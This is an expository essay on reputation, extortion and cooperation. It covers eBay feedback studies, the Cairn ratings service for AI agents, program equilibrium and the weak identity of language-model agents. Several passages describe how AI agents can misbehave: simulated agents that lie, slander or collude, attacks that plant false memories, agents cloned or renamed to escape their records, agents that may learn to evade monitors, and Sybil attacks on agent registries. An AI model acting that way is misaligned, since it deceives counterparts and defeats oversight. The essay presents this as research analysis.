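In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what such a score is worth. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new names. Under the established name, 63% of the lots sold, against 56% under the new ones, and buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more. The same dealer provided the same service under every name,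 so the difference measures the value of the established name. The 8.1% estimate is uncertain, with a likely range from just below zero to about 18%.

The researchers then bought from three of the new sellers and left one or two complaints about each. They sold another 35 pairs, and the complaints had no effect on what buyers would pay. This doesn't fit well with the idea that third parties refuse to deal with offenders. Buyers may not have looked at the complaints, or one bad report may not have worried them. Results elsewhere vary. One earlier study of collectible coins, reviewed by Resnick and colleagues, found that a third negative rating cut the price by 11%.

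Negative ratings were also rare, partly because sellers retaliated. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed 700,000 eBay transactions in seven countries. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases, typically within a day of the buyer's. A buyer who left a negative rating had a 47% chance of getting one in return. Many buyers also sold on eBay and needed good scores, so some kept quiet about bad purchases or waited for the seller to rate first.

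Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. In one, neither side saw the other's rating before submitting its own. In the other, buyers could add a detailed rating of the seller that the seller couldn't answer. The old system achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Detailed ratings improved this by 27%, while the improvement from hidden ratings was smaller and could have been due to chance.

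eBay introduced anonymous detailed ratings in 2007. Some buyers then gave a seller the worst detailed rating and a positive public one, and sellers retaliated against them in only 0.4% of cases. In 2008 eBay went further and moved to what was essentially a one-sided system, in which buyers rate sellers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used this change as a natural experiment and found that sellers with poor ratings tended to get better ones afterwards, though they still lagged behind the rest.

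For some years eBay also deleted ratings when both sides agreed to withdraw them, so that a seller could make up for a bad sale. But a seller could also use ratings as a threat, by answering a complaint with a negative rating and then offering to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. One advice column recommended this. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found that sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked for a withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who had not. Their requests succeeded no more often. Bolton and colleagues favor the explanation that buyers who felt badly treated refused to give in, even when this left them worse off. In their laboratory version, the option to withdraw ratings still reduced trust and honesty.

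Fear of retaliation is one reason for rating inflation, the drift of nearly all scores towards the maximum. In *Engineering cooperation*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels cite research showing that eBay traders' share of positive ratings averaged 99.3%, with a median of 100%. In *Engineering Trust*, they discuss an estimate that buyers are at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. People with a mildly bad experience often say nothing, perhaps because they aren't sure whose fault it was. An automatic log would avoid some of this because it doesn't depend on unhappy buyers being willing to complain, but somebody would still have to decide who was at fault.

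### Cairn, a ratings service for AI agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, September 2026) presents Cairn, a service through which AI agents share ratings of websites, tools and other agents. An agent looks up a rating before using something and submits its own afterwards, with a written reason. To collect ratings without relying on anyone to submit them, the researchers built an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code in which a small language model reads each tool call and part of its result and writes the rating.

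Scores run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5, with a separate confidence figure that starts at 0. One rating of 0 lowers a new score only to 0.46, so a single hostile rater can't do much harm. Ten such ratings in quick succession lower it to about 0.18. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, because tools and services change. If nobody rates the agent again, its score returns to about 0.44 after nine days. This decay may suit a faulty website, but it lets a dishonest agent recover most of its score by waiting.

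Chard and colleagues tested the scoring with simulated agents, some of which followed dishonest rules.

| Simulated agent | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent liar | Always answers wrongly, rates truthfully | Almost all exposed, as long as others kept using them |
| Slanderer | Answers wrongly and rates everyone 0 | Little harm while in the minority; close to half, almost every honest agent looked bad |
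| Colluder | Serves and praises only its own group | The scores exposed the group only while it was a minority |
| Camouflaged agent | Answers correctly at first, then wrongly | The scores exposed 95% within the simulated period |

Shared records suddenly stop protecting against slander and collusion at about the point where honest raters lose their majority. This matters more for software agents than for medieval merchants, since one owner may be able to create many raters easily.

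Boycotts also caused a problem in the simulation. The researchers measured how well the system identified liars with the F1 score, which is 1 when the system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they merely favored those with good scores, but it fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score. Once agents stopped dealing with the suspects, they no longer produced the ratings that would have confirmed the suspicion. A complete boycott protects its members for a while, but it stops new evidence from coming in, and in Cairn the old evidence fades within days.

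Warnings were also harder to find than praise. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real data by task, the tool an agent had used appeared in the top five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad. Not finding a complaint is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

In a field test, a language model rated comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It placed about 10% of the agents in a clearly low-rated group, mostly for lazy or self-promoting comments. The site's own popularity score was almost unrelated to these ratings. None of these tests involved bargaining or threats, so they show how well a shared record can identify bad service but provide little evidence about extortion.

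### Who would read a log of threats

A log that records which firm paid also records who threatened it. Suppose a claimant gains 1 by threatening the firm with a made-up claim, and also does ordinary business worth 0.1 with each of many other firms. If more than ten of those firms read the log and stop dealing with the claimant, it loses more than it gained. It would then do better not to threaten anyone, and the firm would never have to choose between paying and refusing.

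This works only if the claimant has ordinary business to lose. A firm can't refuse to receive a threat the way a Maghribi merchant could refuse to hire a dishonest agent. An agent that only extorts loses nothing in a boycott, and it may be able to start again easily under a new name. Like any claimant with a reputation to build, it may even welcome the publicity. A marketplace that decides who may enter, as the fairs did, has more power over such an agent than any number of separate firms.

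The two kinds of reader also have different incentives to read the log. Suppose it costs 0.001 to read one agent's record. An extortionist can read the records of 1,000 firms for 1, pick out the twenty that always pay, and gain 20. A firm that checks 1,000 customers also spends 1, but it recovers this only if at least one of them would have extorted 1 from it. If fewer than one in 1,000 customers is an extortionist, the firm has no reason to check, though the extortionist still does. Once reading costs almost nothing, both sides will read everything, and the result depends on what they can do with the information.

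The law merchant suggests how a shared record could warn firms about extortionists without giving extortionists a list of easy targets. The judge's record listed offenders who had not paid their judgments but not their victims, and traders asked about a particular partner instead of browsing through everyone. A log of disputes between agents could likewise name claimants whom an arbitrator found to have made up a claim, and keep private which firms had paid. This requires an arbitrator who can tell made-up claims from honest ones, and victims who are willing to come forward. The eBay evidence suggests that many victims won't if the other side can retaliate, and that anonymity helps.

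The record keeper could also become an extortionist. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. They find an equilibrium in which traders refuse to pay because they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand repeatedly. The judge would gain nothing by threatening them and would lose a query fee, so the judge makes no threats. The argument is the same as the one against concessions, except that only the judge needs to remember the payment.

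This defense works only if traders care more about the future than honest trade alone requires. In the earlier example, a trader who refuses the bribe misses one trade and keeps future trade worth 2. A trader who pays a small bribe, cheats the next partner and then leaves the market gets almost 2.5, so paying is better. If traders value each trade at 85% of the one before instead of 80%, future trade is worth about 2.8 and they refuse the bribe. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real unpaid judgment, since the judge and the guilty trader would both profit.

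## The case that reading an agent's policy makes its past irrelevant

A claimant reads a firm's log to predict what the firm's agent will do next. The agent's next move depends on its policy and on the inputs the policy receives, such as the demand, the evidence and anything in the agent's memory. A claimant who already knows the policy and its inputs can work out that move without the log, which on this view is useful only as evidence about the policy.

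### What a log adds

Suppose a claimant thinks the firm's agent has one of two policies, each equally likely. One refuses every demand, and the other refuses one demand in ten, at random. The claimant's estimate of *q*, the chance of a refusal, is the average of 1 and 0.1 weighted by how likely each policy is, so it starts at 0.55. The claimant then reads a log of two refusals. The first policy would always produce this log, and the second would produce it one time in a hundred. The first policy is now about 99% likely, and *q* rises to about 0.99. A single payment in the log would have ruled out the first policy and lowered *q* to 0.1.

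The log changes *q* only by changing the weights. If the claimant reads the policy, one weight becomes 1 and the other 0, and no log can change them. An agent that refuses one demand in ten at random will refuse the next one with probability 0.1, even if it refused in all of its last five disputes. In symbols, P(refusal | policy, inputs, log) = P(refusal | policy, inputs).

If claimants could read the policy of a firm's agent, the firm would have no reputational stake in a single dispute. If a recorded payment of 1 makes each of 1,000 later claimants 0.1 more likely to demand the same amount, it costs the firm 101 in expectation. If those claimants read the policy instead, the payment doesn't change their expectations and costs the firm only 1.

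A policy also covers cases that have never come up. A log of fifty small refunds is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a claim a hundred times larger, but the agent's policy determines that too.

The argument holds only if the claimant knows the policy's inputs, can work out what the policy does, and has read the policy the agent will really follow. The past may be one of the inputs. If a firm's policy is "pay the first fifty claims each month and refuse the rest," the claimant needs to know how many claims the firm has paid this month, though it can ignore everything else in the log. Some inputs may be private, such as the firm's own view of whether it would win in court. Working out what a policy does can also be hard, even with the full text.

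### A firm that publishes its rule

Suppose a new firm with no history publishes its agent's policy, which is to pay proven claims and refuse all others. A claimant with an invented claim and no proof would lose 2 by making a demand, so it makes none, even before the firm's first dispute. A claimant with proof that its goods were faulty would gain 1, so it makes a demand. A firm that had to prove its resolve by refusing demands might need four disputes and lose 12, and would deter honest claimants too.

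In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that economists have long studied this kind of one-sided transparency as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, in public, and the other responds. He thinks countries do something similar with rules like "We don't negotiate with terrorists," which he compares to a line in a country's source code.

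The rule depends on a reliable test for proof. If forging a receipt costs a claimant 0.2, it gains 0.8 from a false claim. The rule also deters only those who read it. If five of 100 would-be cheats don't read it, the firm has five disputes and loses 15, which is still much less than it would lose by paying all 100.

Now suppose the firm has 100 customers, ten of whom have a proven claim worth 1, and compare three policies it could publish.

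| Published policy | Who makes a demand | What the firm loses on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pay any demand | All 100 | 100 |
| Pay proven claims, refuse all others | The ten with proof | 10 |
| Refuse every demand | Nobody | 0 |

Refusing every claim saves the firm the payouts, but customers can read that policy before they buy. If thirty of them each take business worth 0.5 elsewhere, the firm loses 15 and would have done better to pay the ten proven claims.

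A policy of "pay any demand" is disastrous for a firm. A log exposes such a firm only after it has paid someone, but an extortionist who can read policies would also find firms with this policy that nobody has ever threatened.

A firm could end up in nearly the same position by paying whenever a dispute would cost more, which is the best response to any single demand. If claimants can read this policy and choose how much to ask for, each will ask for just under 3, since a dispute costs the firm 3. The 100 customers would then take almost 300 in total. The firm might have lost much less if nobody could read its policy, because claimants who estimated *q* at above one third would have stayed away.

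### When both sides can read

The claimant's agent has a policy too, and the firm's agent may be able to read it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analysed what happens when two programs read each other before they act. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. In Oesterheld's version, each player can either give the other 3 ("cooperate") or take 1 for itself ("defect"). If both give, each ends up with 3, and if both take, each ends up with 1. If one takes while the other gives, the taker ends up with 4 and the giver with nothing. Taking leaves a player 1 better off whatever the other does, so two strangers who meet once will both take.

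In Tennenholtz's version, each owner submits a program that chooses a move for them and can read the other owner's program. This uses the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both owners submit the same program, which cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each owner gets 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the owner who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, which means that neither owner could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

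The owners may never have met and may never meet again, and the programs keep no record. Here the program's text supplies the threat of punishment that repeated trade provides among people.

This program's weakness is that it recognizes only exact copies of itself. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two programs that follow the same rule in different programming languages would also defect against each other. Owners who talk beforehand can agree to use identical code, but the code of agents from two unrelated companies will almost never match.

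Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament where people submitted short programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Many of them searched the opponent's code for a phrase indicating that it would cooperate. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which he thinks the winning program contained the right words but defected anyway.

### Programs that look for proofs

A better program would look at what its opponent does and ignore how its code is written. One way is to search for a mathematical proof about the opponent's behavior. A simple example is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and defects otherwise. When the opponent is a copy of the program, the two halves of the statement mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial and both cooperate. Extra spaces or comments in one copy's code make the proof slightly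 longer but don't prevent it.

The best-known program of this kind is stricter. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, provided its proof system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates with an opponent that is going to defect. Two copies of it cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both proof searches to fail and both copies to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of some 100 computer science graduate students and faculty predicted that both would defect.

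The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It concerns statements that would be true if someone proved them. If it is possible to prove that "a proof of P would make P true," the theorem guarantees that P itself has a proof. Applied to the two copies, the argument runs as follows:

1. By its code, each copy cooperates if it finds a proof that the other copy cooperates.
2. The copies are identical, so a proof that one cooperates is a proof that both do. It follows from the code alone that a proof of cooperation would lead both to cooperate.
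3. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that both cooperate.
4. Each copy finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The proof of the theorem relies on a self-referential sentence, which Critch and colleagues describe as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Suppose the agents verify it. They can then also verify that they will cooperate, and so they do. This shows that the sentence is true, and the agents can verify it by following the same reasoning, so they cooperate. Critch and colleagues compare this to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

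The same logic can also produce conflict. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect seems friendlier, but two copies of it defect against each other. A proof of defection would lead both to defect, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues infer that two organizations may get along mainly because neither understands the other well, and that revealing their inner workings could set them against each other. They recommend that an organization about to do so first adopt the stricter rule of cooperating only once it knows the other will. If they are right, two agents with a long record of peaceful dealings could start fighting after reading each other's policies, and no one could have predicted it from the record.

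They also imagine a document that two organizations could sign after inspecting each other's policies, staff and culture. It would state that each is ready to cooperate once it knows that the other will, and that both can tell this from the document. Unlike a contract, the document would add no enforcement. It would work only because each organization's internal rules lead it to act on the statement.

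Early versions of these results assumed unlimited computing power. Barasz et al. (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, set up the general theory of such programs, which they call modal agents. They added a note in 2021 that nobody had yet proved the equivalent results for programs with limited resources, though Critch had by then settled the simplest case. Critch's program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of the program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, and defect if it is too low. Two different programs with different limits also cooperate if both follow this rule and their limits are high enough. Critch stresses that this happens with "no iteration or reputation to be earned in the game."

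A real program would also need to find the proof in reasonable time. If it tries every possible string in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a program could try likely proofs first, and that one starting with the known proof of their theorem would finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only if the opponent's code is clear enough to prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that such proofs may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, which is the case that matters most for today's agents.

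### Programs that run each other

The alternative is to run the opponent's program, and the obvious rule is to copy the move it makes. This works if only one side does it, but if both do, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision.

The same problem can arise without computers. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

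*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple solution. The program cooperates with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 5%, two such programs go through an average of 19 simulations before one of them cooperates without simulating the other. Each program in the chain copies the one it simulated, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

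Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates 5% of the time, so the defector gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. In general the defector gets 1 + 3ε, so cooperation remains the best response as long as ε is at most two thirds. A smaller ε reduces the defector's gain from exploitation but makes the simulations take longer.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulating program does the same with simulated rounds. Similarly, a claimant's agent that can run a copy of the firm's agent could see how the copy responds to a thousand different demands, without needing a log of real ones.

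This method doesn't require anyone to understand the opponent's code, so it could work with neural networks. With three or more players, however, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the tenth level alone contains more than 600. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go, so they all stop together. A program that cannot see how many levels lie above it cannot tell whether it is being simulated, so it cannot choose to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real encounter. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that text comparison can.

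Owners don't all have to choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that the simulating program and the main proof-based programs cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The simulating program copies its opponent, so the opponent can easily prove that it will cooperate if the opponent does. But the text-comparing program defects against all of them. The proofs cover only the prisoner's dilemma, where it is obvious what cooperation means.

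In this literature, the closest thing to a firm that pays any demand is a program that always cooperates. Oesterheld's simulating program cooperates with such a program, though it could defect at no risk and get 4 instead of 3. Filan finds this sad. Oesterheld is less sure, because a program that looks harmless may be part of a test. Its owner might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that defects against anyone who would defect against the first.

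Barasz et al. designed a program called PrudentBot that exploits unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. Critch and colleagues think that programs like PrudentBot could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would also make it harder for unconditional defectors to survive. As of 2022, it was unclear whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computing power would work.

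### Good and bad equilibria

Readable programs make cooperation possible, but they also make many other outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing separately, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. Each program does its part if the other programs have the same text, and otherwise does whatever hurts the deviating player most. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, and the original ones were about players who meet repeatedly. Tennenholtz gets many of the same outcomes from a single encounter, but not those that depend on taking turns or on a joint lottery.

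In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting. Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.4. The first player has an incentive to defect as well, but the second player's program would then always defect, leaving the first with 1. The first player has no reason to leave this arrangement as long as the second cooperates at least a third of the time.

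Kalai and colleagues extend the result with commitment devices, which set a player's move according to the other player's device. One of their examples is a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive with everyone else. All the lawyers know one another's types. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, and they reach a cooperative settlement. Each lawyer responds to the other's type and not to the other's eventual move, which avoids the circularity in the two shops' advertisements.

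They also show how devices can share a prize that cannot be divided. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Two programs that randomize separately can average at most 3.125 each, by giving way three times in eight. Two devices that hold a joint lottery can average 5 each. Each player submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and the first player wins if the numbers match and the second if they don't. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't improve its chances. Anyone who refuses to take part faces a fight and gets at most 2.

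But both players fighting is an equilibrium too. Kalai and colleagues prove that their devices can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including wasteful and lopsided ones. They warn that the players need a lot of coordination to settle on a good outcome, like a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office who must both sign the same contract from a huge stack to complete a sale. They expect talking beforehand to help.

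The claims example shows how wide the range is. The firm can limit its loss to 1 by paying, and the claimant can secure 0 by making no demand. Devices could therefore sustain a world with no demands, one in which every claimant makes a demand and gets paid, and anything in between. They could even sustain a lottery in which the claimant makes no demand 40% of the time, the firm pays 50% of the time, and the two have a dispute 10% of the time. On average, the firm would lose 0.8 and the claimant would gain 0.3, so both would do better than they can guarantee themselves, even though disputes would waste 0.5 on average. Each player can learn which of these outcomes to expect by reading the other's policy, but that doesn't make the outcome a good one.

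An arrangement that suits both players can also hurt others. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price wins no customers from rivals who match it at once, so the promises can allow every shop to charge what a monopolist would. Customers may nonetheless see them as a sign of fierce competition.

### Facts the policy doesn't reveal

A record can also be evidence about private facts. In Lee and Liu's model, claimants study a firm's past verdicts to find out whether its legal position is good. If the firm published the policy "settle the cases we expect to lose and fight the rest," claimants would still want to see the verdicts, because the policy doesn't reveal which cases the firm expects to lose. The record becomes redundant only if the firm can also prove the facts about its legal position.

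Sometimes firms will disclose private information simply because they can prove it. If they can prove how strong their position is, the strongest will do so. The next strongest must then do the same to avoid being grouped with weaker firms, and so on until only the weakest has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies cases where it fails because the proof would also reveal something else.

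In their main example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first offers to divide it without knowing how strong the second's army is. If the second country is strong, it could avoid a war by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose the first country would gain 2 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 3 from an attack on the wrong one. Without an inspection it has to guess, expects to lose 0.5, and doesn't attack. After an inspection it would attack and gain 2. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and they go to war.

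DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side use a program that discloses that side's private information only under certain conditions. The strong country's program admits the inspectors only if the first country's program will accept a fair division and not attack. Otherwise, the first country learns nothing and faces punishment. These programs let the two sides reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could expect under punishment, including every such outcome that wastes nothing.

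The firm in the claims example might have delivery records that prove a parcel arrived on time but also list its other customers. Its agent could show these records only to claimants' agents whose policy is to drop the claim on proof of delivery and not use the customer list. If its agent couldn't set this condition, the firm might prefer to pay a false claim or go through a dispute.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also turn this into a working program, using random stopping as Oesterheld does. The program sometimes cooperates without checking, so a cheat can gain a little, but they show that the gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. That is about 2% of the largest payoff if ε is 1%, and about 11% if ε is 5%.

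Publishing an agent's program can reveal facts that its owner wants to keep private. If a seller's agent has the instruction "accept anything above 40", any buyer who reads it learns the seller's lowest price. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate part of the code. Alternatively, the two agents could send copies of themselves into a sealed environment, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what they have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

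They describe this as an ideal that no current human institution or AI system meets. Neural networks have no readable list of commitments, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained separately could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

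## The case that language-model agents cannot carry a reputation

A log helps a claimant only if it describes the same agent the claimant will meet. Medieval traders could take this for granted, since Abūn ben Sadaqa was still the same person after an accusation ruined his name. Hu and colleagues argue that a language-model agent can become a different agent, and that rating such agents does more harm than good because people who trust a high score will entrust the agent with more than they should.

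An agent's rating has been compared to the credit score of a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition involving two or more distinct personality states with memory gaps between them. The score is attached to the person's name, but the personality that borrows money may not be the one that repaid the last loan.

### Conditions that agents fail to meet

Hu and colleagues collect eight conditions for a working reputation from biology, game theory, economics and computer science. The rated party must keep one identity, behave roughly as it has before, and keep dealing with the same community. Both sides must remember what happened, and outsiders must be able to observe it. A bad reputation must hurt its holder, a new identity must be hard to get, and others must learn from seeing offenders punished. People roughly meet these conditions because each of them has one body, which persists,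 suffers and cannot be easily copied.

Language-model agents differ in four ways. First, their parts are interchangeable. One name may even cover several models that share the work, and the user cannot tell which one answered.

Second, developers set an agent's character through training and the prompt, and a new instruction can change it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Even without a new instruction, models drift from their trained character, and they do so about seven times faster in therapy-style and philosophical conversations.

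Third, the model does not learn from what happens to it, because its weights stay fixed during use. A punishment survives only as text in a memory store, which the owner can wipe and outsiders can tamper with. One attack planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time just by sending them queries. In a thought experiment by Hu and colleagues, an agent told that it has served a prison sentence writes remorseful sentences until its context is reset, then behaves as before.

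Fourth, copies cost almost nothing. An owner can delete an agent with a bad name and start an identical one within seconds.

The points about memory and suffering matter less for the firm and its claimants than they may seem to. Kreps and Wilson's model only requires that whoever chooses the chain store's policy will lose money later, whether or not the store feels anything. A firm's owner remembers a costly dispute and can rewrite the agent's prompt, even if the agent forgets. The log loses its value when it no longer predicts what the agent will do, or when the owner can discard it without losing anything.

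Hu and colleagues also report that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated language-model agents, succeeds when identities and configurations stay fixed and nobody manipulates the ratings. They take this to confirm that reputation works only under conditions that open networks don't provide. The result also suggests that the obstacle lies partly in how people deploy agents, and rules on deployment can change.

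### Three ways to escape a record

The simplest way to evade a reputation system is to keep an agent's name and change its model or instructions. A shop's agent might earn 5,000 good ratings and keep them after the shop switches it to a cheaper model or tells it to reject every refund. This can also happen without the shop intending it, because cloud providers update the models behind their services without notice.

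An owner can also keep the same agent but change its name. A firm whose log shows that it pays under pressure can register again under a new name and start with an empty log.

The last method is to clone an agent that others trust. An outsider sends it enough queries to reproduce its behavior in another model, alters the copy, and runs it under a new name. The copy has no ratings of its own, but counterparts may trust it because it behaves like the agent they know.

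Speed makes this easier, because an agent can complete thousands of small honest deals in a few hours and then cheat on a large one. A human swindler would need months to prepare the same fraud.

Hu and colleagues want to replace ratings with controls that act while an agent is working. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, and any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Monitors would compare its actions with a declared specification, and the system would restrict or shut down an agent that deviated. They admit it is unclear how fine-grained the link to the configuration should be, and that agents may learn to evade the monitors.

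These controls prevent dishonesty better than they prevent giving in to demands. A monitor can stop an agent from stealing because theft breaks a rule, but the rules allow it to pay a demand to avoid a more expensive dispute. Claimants would therefore still want to know how often the firm does this.

### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a large community whose members can change names at will. Members meet at random for trades like those in Milgrom and colleagues' market. Two honest partners gain 1 each, while a cheat gains 2 from an honest partner, who loses 1. Everyone can look up the complete history of every name. In each round some members leave and new ones replace them.

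If names are permanent, partners can keep everyone honest by punishing whoever cheated in the last round. This fails when anyone can freely take a new name, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer, and the others treat newcomers well.

Honesty can survive if newcomers "pay their dues," meaning they tolerate being cheated some of the time by established members. Suppose members stay for ten rounds on average. An established member who cheats an honest partner gains 1 and must then return under a new name. To cancel that gain, established members have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. The returning cheat then earns about 1.1 less in the next round than it would have under its old name. It has a 90% chance of staying for that round, so its expected loss is about 1.

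Genuine newcomers are treated the same way as returning cheats, since nobody can tell them apart. Over a whole stay, the average member loses about 0.5 of the 10 it could have earned, or 5%. If members stay for only four rounds, established members must cheat 76% of newcomers, and the average loss rises to 14%. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the community is large and people sometimes cheat by mistake, no other arrangement does noticeably better.

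In the claims example, new firms have to pay for disputes before they gain a reputation. If one new firm in 100 is committed to refusing, Levine and Fudenberg's reasoning gives a limit of four demands. But if, for every genuinely new firm, nine others return under new names after paying too often, only one new name in 1,000 belongs to a committed refuser. The limit then rises to six, and a new firm may have to spend 18 on disputes instead of 12.

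Names that are easy to replace also limit the loss from a concession. If one visible payment leads 1,000 later claimants to make demands, the firm loses 1,001 by paying. If it can drop the name after paying and refuse six demands under a new one, it loses at most 19. The claim that shared logs increase the loss from every concession therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new name.

### Records that owners can edit

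An owner who can't abandon an agent's name may still be able to erase bad entries from its record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) is motivated by online sellers who use bribes and threats to get rid of bad reviews. In the model, players meet random partners, see their records, and decide after each encounter whether to keep or erase the new entry in their own. The results also hold if players show each partner a selection of past entries, as an agent could if it kept its own certificates.

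Earlier theory found that cooperation becomes easier as people stay longer and have more future business to lose. Pei finds that if players can edit their own records and live long enough, they cheat almost all the time. Their records never get worse, because they can delete bad entries. Once an agent has 500 good entries, one more adds almost nothing, so it has no reason to be honest. In a community of long-lived players, most have reached this point.

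Some cooperation can survive when lifespans are neither very short nor very long, but only if cheating an honest partner brings a larger gain than cheating another cheat. Pei describes an equilibrium with two ranks. Seniors have at least one honest deal on record and cheat everyone. Juniors have none, so they deal honestly with seniors, and sometimes with one another, to become seniors. If cheating a cheat brings an equal or larger gain, no cooperation survives in any equilibrium that is robust to small private differences in payoffs, at least when records show only a player's own conduct. This reverses earlier findings, in which such payoffs made cooperation easier.

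In Friedman and Resnick's model the two gains are equal, and cooperation survives because a player can escape a bad entry only by giving up all its good ones. Letting owners edit their logs can therefore do more damage than letting them change names. If firms could delete their payments, every firm would show claimants only refusals.

### What identity schemes identify in 2026

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) originally proposed a public registry that identified each agent by a web domain and a blockchain address. In a later version, an agent is a token on the blockchain that points to a file with its name, its description and the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can edit the file and transfer the token. Ratings are attached to the token's number, so a buyer also gets the seller's reputation.

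In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, an AI developer objected that the language model was not part of an agent's signature, although it strongly affects how the agent behaves. The reply was that services which depend on a particular model could have validators check it, and that for others it was fine to rely on reputation. But by mid-May 2026 the registry meant for such checks had not launched on the main networks, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

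That study examined the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, where owners had registered more than 170,000 agents. Depending on the blockchain, 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid file and at least one working address. Making or destroying a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on the most expensive blockchain and less than half a cent on the others. The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Removing those reviewers' ratings left 78% and 87% of the rated agents on two blockchains with no valid rating, and 16% on the third.

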